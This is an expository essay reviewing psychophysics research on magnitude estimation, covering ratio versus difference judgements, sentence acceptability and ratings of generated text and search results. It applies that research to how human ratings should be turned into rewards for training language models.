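Luce and Steingrimsson tested the conditions that the theory needs, without fitting ψ or W. One condition is that doubling the loudness of a two-ear sound gives the same result as doubling the sound in each ear and then combining them. This condition failed in 2 of 8 tests. A condition for adding loudness across the ears failed in 5 of 24 tests, and the commutative property for intervals held for all four listeners. The groups were small, but the results are good enough to take the theory seriously for loudness. The method would be hard to apply to chatbot answers, because nobody has a way to present two answers at once so that their qualities add, as loudness does across the ears.

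### The shape of W

If researchers knew that everyone's W followed the same formula, they would need only a few judgements from each person to find that person's version of it. Every candidate formula makes predictions about what people do.

| Form of W | What the person must do |
|---|---|
| p^k | "p times" then "q times" ends where "pq times" does |
| a·p^k | "p times" then "q times" ends where "one times" then "pq times" does |
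| exp(λ(ln p)^μ), for p above 1 | If "p times" then "q times" ends where "t times" does, then "p² times" then "q² times" ends where "t² times" does |
| 1 + b ln p | "Twice", "four times" and "eight times" the same standard are equally spaced in magnitude |

The simple power function requires the multiplicative property, which mostly fails. The second form adds a constant overshoot or undershoot, a. The Regensburg experimenters tested the condition it requires when they added a match before "six times".

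The economist Prelec proposed the third form in 1998 to describe how people weigh probabilities when they gamble. Its condition, called reduction invariance, holds because squaring a number doubles its logarithm, which multiplies every term in the equation by 2^μ and keeps the two sides equal. The same argument works for other powers. Luce and Steingrimsson tested the condition with instructions such as 160% and 80%, and all six listeners violated it. Three of the violations were clear and three were not dramatic. The researchers worried that mixing an increase with a decrease had affected the result, but Zimmer had also rejected the condition using only fractions.

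Both the simple power function and Prelec's function assume that W(1) is 1, meaning that people match correctly. *Empirical Evaluation of a Model of Global Psychophysical Judgements* (2007), by Steingrimsson and Luce, drops that assumption. They concluded that most respondents satisfied the general power function a·p^k and the rest appeared to satisfy a similarly generalised version of Prelec's function.

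The Regensburg loudness experiment fits this conclusion less well. Two listeners did the trials with an added match, and a constant overshoot explained only part of the multiplicative violation in their results. Two listeners are too few to overturn a result about most people, but their results show that a constant overshoot is not the right correction for everyone.

Augustin reached the logarithmic form by studying extensions of the multiplicative property. This form is harder to check directly, because a researcher must fix the power of ψ by some other means before testing whether three tones are equally spaced in loudness.

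### What correction cannot do

An estimated W corrects one person's numbers in one task. Among the 69 students, some needed no detectable correction, most needed one that enlarged their big ratios, and a few needed one that shrank them. Applying the group's average curve to everyone would make some people's numbers worse.

The direction of the distortion also depends on the task. Most of the students judged large ratios to be smaller than the product of the steps between them. Fagot's data sets showed the opposite error, with direct judgements that were too extreme, and so did the loudness productions in Regensburg. A correction learned from city distances would therefore increase the error in judgements of heaviness.

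Even within a task, W may change with the instructions. Bernasconi and Seri cite a 1990 study by Hardin and Birnbaum, which found that ratio judgements of the prestige of occupations changed with the range and distribution of the examples in the instructions. This is worrying for ratings of text, because the quality of an answer, like prestige, has no physical scale to keep people's judgements steady. A company that rewrites its guidelines for raters may have to estimate every W again.

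The number of judgements is another obstacle. Comparing every pair takes 10 judgements for five items and 190 for 20. With five items, the cubic model has five quantities to estimate (four relative magnitudes and β), which leaves only five degrees of freedom for checking the fit. A researcher could save effort by estimating a rater's W once, on a small set of answers, and reusing it on new answers. This works only if the rater's W stays the same across sets, so the researcher would have to repeat some of the comparisons later to check that it does.

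## Whether people judge ratios or differences

A person can satisfy the commutative property without judging ratios. The imaginary listener who doubled the loudness for "twice" but added 20 units for "three times" failed the test because they mixed multiplication with addition. Suppose another listener adds 10 units for "twice" and 16 for "three times". If they start at a loudness of 10, "twice" and then "three times" takes them to 20 and then 36, while the other order takes them to 26 and then 36. This listener passes because fixed additions give the same total in either order, just as fixed multiplications give the same product.

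### Turning additions into multiplications

Taking logarithms turns one account into the other. Someone who multiplies ψ by W(p) on hearing "p times" also adds a fixed amount, ln W(p), to ln ψ. The table describes four tones in both ways, for a person who makes each tone "twice as loud" as the one before.

| Tone | As ratios | As steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 3 |

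Either column predicts every setting this person makes, so no number of further doublings or triplings can show which one describes their sensations.

Researchers faced this ambiguity long before Stevens. In 1872, the Belgian physicist Plateau gave eight artists a black disk and a white disk and asked them to paint a grey midway between the two. The artists worked in different lighting but produced almost identical greys. Plateau assumed that "midway" meant equal ratios of sensation, and derived a power law. If he had assumed equal differences, the same greys would have implied a logarithmic law. Narens points out that nothing in the experiment favoured ratios, and that Plateau admitted in a footnote that he chose them because they seemed more rational.

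### Torgerson's conjecture

In 1961, the psychologist Torgerson compared experiments that had asked people to judge ratios with experiments that had asked them to judge differences. The two kinds of experiment produced different scales. If people could judge both accurately, the scales would have matched, apart from their unit and zero. When Torgerson plotted the logarithm of the ratio scale against the difference scale, the points usually fell close to a straight line. This means that stimuli people judged to be separated by equal differences were also judged to be separated by equal ratios. With ordinary numbers, equal differences don't give equal ratios. For example, the steps from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 6 are equal differences, but the first is a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1.5.

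Torgerson conjectured that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, and that they report it as a distance when asked for differences and as a ratio when asked for ratios. In a passage that Narens quotes, Torgerson added that the relation itself is neither, because "ratios and differences belong only to the formal number system".

Part of his evidence came from an experiment Garner published in 1954. Listeners heard a soft tone and a loud one and set a third tone between them, once to make the two differences in loudness equal and once to make the two ratios equal. For tones with loudnesses of 4 and 16, the correct settings would be 10 for equal differences and 8 for equal ratios, which are about 3 decibels apart by the engineering rule. But 13 of the 18 listeners chose the same setting both times.

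### The rank-order test

An experiment with a single standard can't test Torgerson's conjecture properly. If people compare several tones with the same standard, ratios and differences put the tones in the same order. The orders can differ only when both tones in a pair vary. For example, 4/1 is greater than 7/3, but 4 − 1 is less than 7 − 3. Someone who judges both relations should say that the first pair has the larger ratio and the second pair has the larger difference. This test depends only on the order of the answers, so it works even if people's numbers are not veridical.

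*Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) compares judged ratios with judged differences in nine experiments. People judged the heaviness of weights, the loudness and pitch of tones, the darkness of grey papers and dot patterns, the likeableness of adjectives, and how far east or west American cities are. In all nine experiments, pairs of items had nearly the same order whether ranked by judged ratio or by judged difference. The ratios rose roughly exponentially with the differences, as expected if people perceive differences and then express them as ratios.

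The psychologists Rule and Curtis defended the view that people use two operations, dividing when asked for ratios and subtracting when asked for differences. They held that people exaggerate when they turn a perceived magnitude into a number, so that the stated number is the magnitude raised to a power of about 1.47. "Seven times" would then mean a perceived ratio of only 3.8. With perceived magnitudes in this narrower range, ordering pairs by ratio and ordering them by difference would give more similar results, so an experiment might not detect that the two orders differ.

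Birnbaum calculated that with a power of 1.47 the two models should still predict visibly different rank orders, and the one-operation model fitted all nine experiments better. When he let the power vary, the best-fitting value exceeded 3 in all but one experiment. With a power that large, the two-operation model predicts almost the same order as the one-operation model, so it fits nearly as well. Birnbaum rejected such values because separate studies of how people perceive numbers put the power between 1.33 and 1.59. His argument against two operations therefore depends on those studies as well as on the rank orders.

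Two studies of heaviness reached conflicting results. In 1981, Rule, Curtis and Mullin found that judgements of ratios and differences put pairs of weights in two different orders, as their theory predicted. But they had given each group of people a different standard for the ratio judgements. Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984), in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, used the same eight weights, from 20 to 290 grams, and had each of 24 people judge all 64 pairings under both instructions. For 21 of them, the two instructions gave much the same order. One of the other three volunteered that he had decided there were exactly eight weights, numbered them from 1 to 8 in his head, and calculated his answers.

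A second experiment showed why comparing groups is risky. Each person judged every weight against one standard, after reading instructions with example answers that went up to either 4 or 32. People with a 56-gram standard judged the heaviest weight to be, on average, 5.6 times as heavy as the standard if their examples stopped at 4, and 17.1 times as heavy if their examples went up to 32. A third group, with an 84-gram standard and examples up to 32, gave an average of 11.7. Comparing 5.6 with 11.7 would suggest that the heaviest weight is a larger multiple of the heavier standard than of the lighter one, which is impossible. Rule, Curtis and Mullin gave all their groups the same examples, but Mellers and colleagues argue that changing the standard can also change how people use numbers.

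Line length may be an exception to the pattern of people using one operation to judge both ratios and differences. A 1975 experiment found that people ordered pairs of lengths differently when judging ratios than when judging differences, and a later one found the same for area and volume. Mellers and colleagues suggest that a length is already a distance between two positions, so it has a true zero and people can take ratios of it.

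### How subtraction can produce consistent ratios

People who perceive only differences can still give numbers that multiply correctly. Birnbaum attributes this to the examples that experimenters put in the instructions. A typical set, which assigns 100 to a pair of equal stimuli, appears below next to the steps a person might use to rate differences.

| Perceived difference, in steps | Matching example | Number |
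|---|---|---|
| −3 | one eighth | 12.5 |
| −2 | one fourth | 25 |
| −1 | one half | 50 |
| 0 | equal | 100 |
| 1 | twice | 200 |
| 2 | four times | 400 |
| 3 | eight times | 800 |

Suppose b is one step above a, and c is two steps above b. A person who uses this table will call b twice a, c four times b, and c eight times a. These answers obey the triangle rule exactly, even though the person only added steps and took the doubling from the instructions.

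The judgements of American cities show this happening where ratios make no sense, because easterliness has no natural zero. People still answered when asked how many times as far east Philadelphia is as San Francisco, and a ratio model fitted their answers well. But taking the ratios literally gave different mental maps for easterliness and westerliness, while treating the answers as differences gave a single map for both. A rater who says that one essay is four times as good as another may likewise be giving a consistent answer to a question that has no literal meaning for them.

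Teaching people how ratios and differences work may not lead them to judge the two differently. In *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, Rose and Birnbaum (1975) had people divide a line so that the lengths matched either the ratio of two written numerals or the difference between them. The answers to the two tasks were nearly identical, even though anyone can calculate with numerals. Answers from participants who had received lessons in ratios and differences looked no different from the others.

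### Is the single relation a difference?

Torgerson thought that researchers would have to decide, and could not discover, whether people judge ratios or differences. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, tried to discover which it was by asking people to compare one comparison with another. Twenty-three students judged the likeableness of people described by a single adjective, such as "sincere" or "mean". They judged simple ratios and differences, and also, for example, how many times as large one difference in likeableness was as another.

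Taken literally, the simple ratios gave "sincere" a value of 2.67, "excited" 1.45, "thrifty" 1.40 and "mean" 0.36. These values reproduced the stated ratios well, but they also implied that "sincere" and "excited" were further apart (1.22) than "thrifty" and "mean" (1.04). When asked directly about differences, most students said "thrifty" and "mean" were further apart.

The students did use two operations when comparing differences with each other. Their "ratios of differences" and "differences of differences" had different rank orders, as real ratios and differences should. Hagerty and Birnbaum think this is because a difference has a true zero, which occurs when two people are equally likeable. One set of values for the adjectives accounted for all six kinds of judgement, assuming that people compared any two adjectives by subtraction.

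A ratio theory can fit the same rank orders if every equation is transformed exponentially, but its equation for "ratios of differences" then needs two different scales for the same adjectives. Assuming that an adjective has the same value in every task, Hagerty and Birnbaum preferred subtraction because it was simpler. *A harmonious note on pitch* (Elmasian and Birnbaum, 1984) gives some independent support, finding that a pitch scale derived from subtraction agrees with the musical scale. Veit likewise concludes, in *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?*, that people use ratios only to compare differences or distances.

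### Why one scale might lead to one relation

Torgerson's conjecture doesn't explain why people would have only one relation. Narens thought it did little more than restate the findings, and he offered an explanation. The proof that "three times" multiplies every loudness by the same number doesn't depend on what the words mean. It works for any instruction that matches each tone to another and keeps them in order, as long as the rule has the same form whatever unit loudness is measured in. "Make this tone louder by as much as b is louder than a" is such an instruction once a and b are fixed. If it belongs to the same ratio scale as "three times", it must also multiply every loudness by a constant, so ratio and difference instructions produce the same kind of step.

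In his 1997 paper, Narens traced this to how people process sensations. He assumed that no level of sensation stands out from the others, so an instruction has to work the same way from every starting level, whether it mentions ratios or differences.

Physical length shows why this assumption matters. Length forms a ratio scale, but joining a particular 5-centimetre stick to every rod does not multiply all the lengths by a constant. The proof doesn't apply because the stick is a landmark, and its length is 5 in centimetres but about 2 in inches. A listener could also use the tones a and b as landmarks. Narens accepts that landmarks may matter when people respond to several stimuli at once, so researchers have to test whether listeners use them.

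In 2003, Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann tested whether people distinguish ratios from differences by mixing the two kinds of instruction. Listeners made a 65-decibel tone two or three times as loud and then raised the result by the difference in loudness between two other tones, or took these steps in the opposite order. Someone who really multiplies and adds loudness should end at a higher level when the addition comes first. Four of the six listeners ended at about the same level in both orders, as Narens predicted. He noted that the other two listeners' results fitted earlier reports that some people do distinguish ratios from differences.

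However, the expected gap was small. The reference tones were at 50 and 58 decibels or at 50 and 62. By the engineering rule, a listener who really doubled or tripled and really added would end only 1.6 to 3.4 decibels higher when the addition came first. In the Regensburg loudness experiment, a gap had to reach about 2.4 decibels to count as a violation. If the settings in 2003 varied as much as those in Regensburg, some of the tests could easily have failed to detect a listener who used both operations.

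### Parallel lines in Padua

In 2007, a psychologist at the University of Padua tested whether people add or multiply when they produce ratios of brightness. Fifteen students adjusted a square on a screen until its brightness was a given number of times, from 1 to 4, that of another square. They then saw the squares one at a time and rated the brightness of each by moving a cursor along a line between a dim reference square and a bright one.

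Suppose the standards have brightnesses of 10, 20 and 30. A student who multiplies will produce 20, 40 and 60 for "twice" and 30, 60 and 90 for "three times", so lines drawn through the two sets of ratings will spread apart. A student who adds 10 for "twice" and 16 for "three times" will produce 20, 30 and 40 for "twice" and 26, 36 and 46 for "three times", so the lines will be parallel.

The students' lines were nearly parallel. In one of the three sets of standards they converged slightly, the opposite of what multiplication predicts. In a second experiment, with 17 people, the adjustable square could start out very bright as well as dark, and the lines were again nearly parallel. The amount people added rose with the logarithm of the stated number.

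This conclusion requires the ratings to be linear, so that equal steps in rating stand for equal steps in brightness. If people instead rated the logarithm of brightness, multiplication would also produce parallel lines. To check, another 15 people rated the total amount of light coming from disks of four sizes and four luminances. Total light should equal perceived area multiplied by perceived brightness. Linear ratings of it should therefore form lines that spread apart, as these did, while logarithmic ratings should form parallel lines.

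That check assumes that people judge total light by multiplying area by brightness. People agreed that a larger or brighter disk gives off more light, but this doesn't show that they multiplied. The Padua experiments are good evidence that people add the two, but only for someone who already trusts the rating scale.

The psychologist also used addition to explain why the multiplicative property fails, supposing that each adjustment adds a constant amount plus an amount that depends on the number. The constant amount becomes a constant overshoot when expressed in ratios instead of steps, and this overshoot explained only part of the gap in the Regensburg experiment.

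### People can learn both relations

Later work suggests that Torgerson was wrong about what people can perceive. In *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison* (Wilson, Morton and colleagues, 2018), people saw two stimuli that differed in brightness, number of dots or area, and responded by clicking along a bar. They learned where to click from feedback based on either the ratio or the difference, without numbers or verbal instructions. They learned both tasks well, with average correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95. In about half of the individual cases, the relation that the feedback ignored also affected where they clicked.

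Wilson and colleagues conclude that the perceptual system computes both ratios and differences, and that the conjecture is false for their task. This doesn't overturn the earlier results, because people may be able to learn a ratio from feedback and still not use it when asked "how many times as loud?" Raters of text also answer a question put in words, and nobody can give them feedback on the true ratio of quality between two essays.

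### Logarithms as an interval measure

If raters perceive only one relation between two answers, calling it a ratio or a difference is partly a convention. The choice changes the scale but not the judgements the scale has to fit. For example, if a rater scores three answers 10, 20 and 40, the second improvement is twice as large as the first on the raw scores, but the two are equal on the scores' natural logarithms, 2.30, 3.00 and 3.69.

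The logarithm of a magnitude estimate may therefore serve as an interval measure, which requires less of the rater than a ratio scale does. The earlier theory left the unit and the power of ψ undetermined. Changing the unit only adds a constant to every logarithm, and changing the power only multiplies every logarithm by a constant. An interval scale allows both changes. If different examples also raise people's numbers to a different power, as Mellers and colleagues found for heaviness, that too only multiplies the logarithms by a constant.

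Taking logarithms doesn't correct a W with some other shape, such as the imaginary rater's logarithmic W. For such a rater, a researcher would have to estimate W, use it to correct the ratio, and then take the logarithm.

The choice is no longer just a convention once somebody wants to compare improvements. Raters can judge directly whether going from 10 to 20 is as big an improvement as going from 20 to 40. Hagerty and Birnbaum's students made judgements of this kind about adjectives, and the logarithms of the stated ratios agreed with the direct judgements of difference much better than the ratios themselves did.

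## Magnitude estimation of sentences and texts

Linguists have used magnitude estimation on sentences since 1996, and their results resemble the ratings behind a reward model more closely than results for tones or lights do. They ask speakers of a language to judge acceptability, which is how good or bad a sentence sounds to them. "What did you buy?" sounds fine to English speakers. "What did you ask if Larry had bought?" sounds odd, and "What did you say Larry bought a shirt and?" sounds worse.

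Bard, Robertson and Sorace introduced the method in the journal *Language* because they thought fixed scales lost information. On a seven-point scale, a reader has to give some sentences the same rating even when one sounds better. With magnitude estimation, readers rated each sentence against a reference sentence and distinguished more than seven levels. Bard and colleagues also had people draw lines whose lengths matched the acceptability of the sentences. The lines agreed with the numbers. As with lights and sounds, this shows that people were consistent, but not that their numbers were accurate.

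Bard and colleagues knew that acceptability has no obvious zero, but they hoped that asking people to judge ratios would at least produce an interval scale.

### Keller's power law

Stevens could plot loudness against sound pressure, but a sentence has no physical intensity. Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, proposed counting the grammatical rules that a sentence breaks instead. He had 34 German speakers rate sentences that broke up to five rules of word order, such as the rule that the verb comes last in a subordinate clause. The curve that fitted their ratings was

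ψ = 2.21 − 1.21 S^0.36

where ψ is acceptability and S is the number of broken rules. The first broken rule lowers acceptability from 2.21 to 1.00, and the second lowers it only to 0.66. The curve fitted better than a straight line, and better still when each rule had its own weight. Keller then fitted the weighted version to seven published data sets in German, Greek and English. The exponent averaged 0.36 again, but it ranged from 0.14 to 0.83.

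Keller's law is weak support for a ratio scale. In Stevens's law, sensation grows from zero, but Keller's law subtracts from a maximum because, as he notes, acceptability has no natural zero. If we extend his curve to a sixth broken rule, acceptability falls to −0.10, and no sentence can be twice as acceptable as that. The weights also come from the same ratings that the law is meant to explain, whereas we can measure sound pressure without asking a listener.

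### Sprouse's test of the commutative property

Magnitude estimation instructions ask participants to use a reference sentence as a unit, which requires them to compare two sentences by ratio, for instance by judging one to be 1.5 times as acceptable as the other. In 2011 the linguist Jon Sprouse tested whether participants can do this by adapting Narens's commutative property and related work by Luce to acceptability. Their judgments did not satisfy the property. Schütze and Sprouse conclude in *Judgment Data* that participants could not make ratio comparisons of two sentences.

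Nobody can adjust a sentence's acceptability the way a listener adjusts a tone's loudness, so a test of acceptability has to use existing sentences, as in the four-item rule. This makes a violation somewhat harder to interpret, because the available sentences may not include one that is exactly twice as acceptable as another. A reader who picks the nearest match introduces an error that a listener with a volume control would avoid.

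Even so, the result is a more serious problem than the results for loudness, because no estimate of W can correct numbers that violate the commutative property.

Schütze and Sprouse suggest that the reason people can't judge ratios of acceptability may be that they have no concept of a sentence with zero acceptability. This can't be the whole explanation, because people gave consistent ratios for easterliness (how far east a place is), which has no zero either. Even without a zero, a reader could treat each number as a fixed step in acceptability, and would still satisfy the commutative property because the steps add up to the same total in any order.

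If the reader's zero moved, though, the order of the two judgments would change the result. Suppose a reader counts acceptability from 0 when the reference sentence is at 10, but from 10 when the reference is at 20 or above. "Twice" takes them from 10 to 20. "Three times" then takes them to 40, because 20 is 10 above the new zero, and three times that is 30 above it. In the other order, "three times" takes them from 10 to 30, and "twice" then takes them to 50.

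### What happens when the reference sentence changes

Sprouse had already found signs of such shifts. In *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, he argued that people who are asked for ratios have to invent a zero, so their numbers may hold only for one reference sentence. He compared two experiments that used the same sentences in the same order but different references. The first used the question about what Larry had bought, and the second used the one about the shirt.

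In the first experiment, people rated questions like the second reference at an average of 0.65 times the first reference. If the ratings are on a ratio scale, dividing all the first experiment's averages by 0.65 should predict the averages in the second. The table shows five of the eight kinds of sentence.

| Example | First reference | Predicted for second reference | Actual for second reference |
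|---|---|---|---|
| What do you wonder whether Sharon spilled by accident? | 0.89 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| What did you doubt the claim that Jesse invented? | 0.79 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| What did Sarah meet the mechanic who fixed quickly? | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| What did Sarah claim she wrote the article and? | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| What does that you bought anger the other students? | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

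The new reference should have multiplied every average by about 1.54, but the actual multiplier ranged from 1.10 to 1.57 across the eight kinds of sentence. The order of the averages was more consistent. The statistically significant differences in the first experiment were also significant in the second, except in comparisons with sentences like the second reference.

In both experiments, readers rated nearly all the ungrammatical sentences at or below the reference sentence and the grammatical sentences above it, even though the second experiment's reference was among the worst sentences in the first experiment. Sprouse suspects that people apply their own division between good and bad sentences, whatever the instructions say. If so, ratings of 80 and 120 against a reference of 100 may mainly reflect whether a reader considers each sentence good or bad.

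People also use far fewer numbers than the method allows. Schütze and Sprouse report that raters reuse a small set of mostly whole numbers, often multiples of five or ten. These raters may be treating magnitude estimation as an ordinary rating scale with no upper limit.

Linguists usually take the logarithm of each estimate before they analyse it. When Sprouse checked four of his experiments, the raw numbers followed a bell curve if each person had rated several sentences of each kind, and taking logarithms destroyed this pattern. A bell curve doesn't prove that equal steps in the raw numbers stand for equal steps in acceptability, but if readers do use the numbers that way, logarithms will distort the differences they meant to report. The judgements of adjectives in Hagerty and Birnbaum's study supported using logarithms, so researchers may need to check separately for each kind of judgement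 whether logarithms give an interval measure.

### Comparisons with simpler ratings

Extra levels help only if readers use them to convey something about the sentences. Weskott and Fanselow, in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, tested this by having students in Potsdam rate the same German sentences by two methods, one of them magnitude estimation, two weeks apart. Some sentences had the usual word order, and others put an object before the subject, which is grammatical but sounds less natural. They then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings the word order explained. If magnitude estimation captured more information, word order should have explained more of the variation in its ratings.

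| Comparison | Acceptable or not | Seven-point scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object first | 95% in both groups | 96% | 98% |
| Indirect object first | 91% and 83% | 92% | 96% |
| Three word orders, averages for each sentence | not used | 88% | 88% |
| Three word orders, averages for each person | not used | 79% | 54% |

Magnitude estimation did slightly better in the first two experiments, but Weskott and Fanselow considered the methods about equally informative. In the third experiment, with 24 students, the two methods did equally well when the researchers averaged over people, but magnitude estimation did much worse when they looked at each person's averages. The students' numbers varied in ways that word order didn't explain, which Weskott and Fanselow attribute to the freedom to choose any number.

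Some of the lost information might be recoverable. If one student's numbers run from 10 to 1,000 and another's from 50 to 200, the students may agree about the sentences and differ only in how widely they spread their numbers. Weskott and Fanselow divided each answer by the number for the reference sentence and took logarithms, which removes differences in units but not in spread. Removing differences in spread would require fitting a separate slope for each person, as Raj did with ratings of chatbot responses.

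Schütze, Sprouse and a colleague later ran a much larger comparison, in which 936 people judged 298 examples from articles published in *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. The participants used magnitude estimation, a seven-point scale or a choice between two sentences. The results agreed with the linguists' informal judgements about 95% of the time, with a margin of error of just over five percentage points.

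This result is reassuring for anyone who wants to know which of two sentences is better, but it gives little reason to prefer one method over another. It can't show that a sentence rated 200 is twice as acceptable as one rated 100, because the linguists had mostly reported only whether a sentence was acceptable. Schütze and Sprouse consider a direct choice the most sensitive way to detect that two sentences differ. Researchers need numbers to measure the size of the difference, but Sprouse's test casts doubt on those measurements.

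### Ratings of computer-written text

People who evaluate text-writing systems had a practical reason to try magnitude estimation, because a fixed scale can keep raters from recording differences between texts. In an example from *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), a rater gives a badly written weather report the lowest rating, then reads a worse one and cannot rate it any lower. The survey also describes an early use of the method from 2012, in which Siddharthan and Katsos had people judge the causal connectives (words such as "because") that a system had chosen.

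*RankME* (Novikova et al., 2018) combines magnitude estimation with ranking. Raters see several systems' outputs together and give each a number relative to a reference text and to the other outputs. Novikova and colleagues found these ratings significantly more reliable and consistent than those from traditional methods.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a public contest that used magnitude estimation to compare 20 systems and a baseline. Each rater saw five outputs meant to express the same facts. The organisers wanted to rank the systems, so they didn't need to check whether the ratios between the numbers meant anything.

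*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) applied magnitude estimation to replies in conversation. Three models wrote replies to 50 Reddit conversations, and forty paid online workers used each of four methods to judge how readable and coherent the replies were. In one version of magnitude estimation, the reference was a human reply with a value of 100, and in the other, a formula set the reference's value. The table gives the agreement between workers, where 1 is perfect.

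| Method | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.77 | 33 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 42.8 |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 32.5 |

Magnitude estimation took about ten minutes longer but produced the highest agreement. The 0.95 was the only figure that did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance. The reference may have contributed to this agreement. Workers who see a human reply labelled 100 learn roughly where machine replies ought to fall, and those who use this information in the same way will agree whether or not they judge ratios.

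This may have happened in the study, where ratings of readability and coherence correlated at 0.79 when the reference was fixed at 100, compared with 0.10 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference pulled both ratings towards the same number. The contest organisers had collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately to reduce this kind of overlap.

Experience didn't improve agreement either. With the reference at 100, the 33 workers who had never evaluated a dialogue system agreed closely on readability (0.95), but the seven with experience agreed much less (0.38). Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but companies that train reward models often rely on raters who do this work regularly.

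Fixed scales remained the usual choice. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used Likert scales, which offer a fixed set of numbered points. Likert scales were also the most common method in the papers reviewed in *Text Generation* (2024).

Language models now rate text too, and their ratings can be consistent across sessions. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) had several GPT models rate metaphors for qualities such as familiarity in two independent sessions. When the requests went directly to the models through a programming interface, ratings from the two sessions correlated above 0.90. The study didn't use magnitude estimation, but the same caution about consistency applies, because a model that repeats the same distorted numbers in every session would correlate perfectly with itself.

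### Ratings of search results

Search engine evaluation is a closer parallel to reward training, because evaluators turn judgements into numerical gains. Experts may label documents as irrelevant, marginally relevant, relevant or highly relevant, but someone then has to decide how much larger the gain should be for a highly relevant document than for a less relevant one, just as Llama 2's developers chose numbers for grades of preference.

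*The Benefits of Magnitude Estimation Relevance Assessments for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Turpin, Scholer and colleagues, 2015) proposed getting these values from raters. *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues) extended the work to 4,269 documents on 18 search topics, with more than 50,000 judgements from online workers. The workers first practised on three lines and answered a question to show that they understood the topic. They then saw eight documents, one at a time, and gave each a positive number of their choice and a short explanation.

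The workers' instructions were to compare each document with the one before rather than with a fixed reference, so a document half as relevant would get half the previous number. This avoids tying every answer to one document, but an error in one comparison can carry over into all the later ones.

On average, the workers' numbers put documents in the same order as the experts' labels. But when Maddalena and colleagues used the numbers to set the gains, the ranking of search engines changed substantially, including at the top, partly because workers disagreed about how much a given difference in relevance mattered.

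For anyone training a reward model, this shows that the size of ratings can change which system wins even when people broadly agree on the order, but not that the new ranking is better. Maddalena and colleagues rely on the psychophysics literature for the claim that magnitude estimation gives a ratio scale, an assumption that failed for acceptability judgments.

### From acceptability to helpfulness

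Whether Sprouse's result applies to chatbot answers depends on why his readers failed. If they failed because the scale had no zero, ratings of overall quality have the same problem, since it is hard to say what an answer with no quality would be. Relevance and helpfulness have more natural zeros, in a document about an unrelated subject and an answer that leaves the user no better off. But some answers, such as dangerous medical advice, are worse than no answer, and no ratio can sensibly compare them with good ones. Raters could at best judge ratios among the answers that help.

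People's habits with numbers probably carry over whatever they are rating. Raters of answers will probably favour round numbers, and their numbers will probably depend on the reference, as they did for triangles, tones and sentences. The line between correct and incorrect answers could have an effect similar to that of the line between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, though the two are not exact counterparts. A rater might put every answer with a mistake below the reference, even if one mistake is trivial and another is dangerous.

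There are also reasons to hope that people would do better with helpfulness. People often weigh how much time or money something saves them, but hardly anyone outside linguistics needs to decide how much worse one ungrammatical sentence is than another. *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios* (2019) found that people judged ratios of length accurately, but that most could not judge ratios of brightness. The researchers suggest that people can generally compare extents by ratio but not intensities. If so, raters may find it easier to judge how much time an answer saves than how good it is, because time saved is an extent and goodness seems more like an intensity.

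Overall quality is also hard to rate because two chatbot answers may differ in accuracy, length, tone and clarity all at once. Acceptability studies mostly avoid this problem, since a linguist can change the order of two words and leave the rest of a sentence alone. A rater might compare A with B mainly on accuracy, and B with C mainly on clarity. There is then no reason to expect the rater's ratios to be consistent with each other, even if the rater could judge ratios of accuracy or clarity perfectly well. Ratings of overall quality therefore seem unlikely to be more consistent than ratings of acceptability, and a narrower question, such as how much time an answer would save, has a better chance of producing consistent ratios.

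## What scale a reward signal needs

Even if raters can give consistent ratios, at least for a narrow question such as how much time an answer would save, a developer still has to turn their numbers into rewards. Some aspects of a reward can change without affecting the trained language model, so raters don't need to get those aspects of their numbers right.

### Changes that make no difference

A language model in training is a policy: for each prompt x, it gives every possible response y a probability π(y|x). Developers usually look for the policy that maximises

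average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The reference model, π_ref, is the language model before this stage of training. The divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from response b to response a. This raises the average reward in proportion to r(a) − r(b). It also raises the penalty, in proportion to β times the difference between ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) and ln(π(b)/π_ref(b)). At the optimum the gain and the cost are equal for every pair of responses, so

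π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

In other words, π is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the same solution and includes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows this solution for three responses that are equally likely under the reference model.

| Rewards | β | Probabilities after training |
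|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 100, 101, 102 | 1 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 1.7%, 4.7%, 93.6% |

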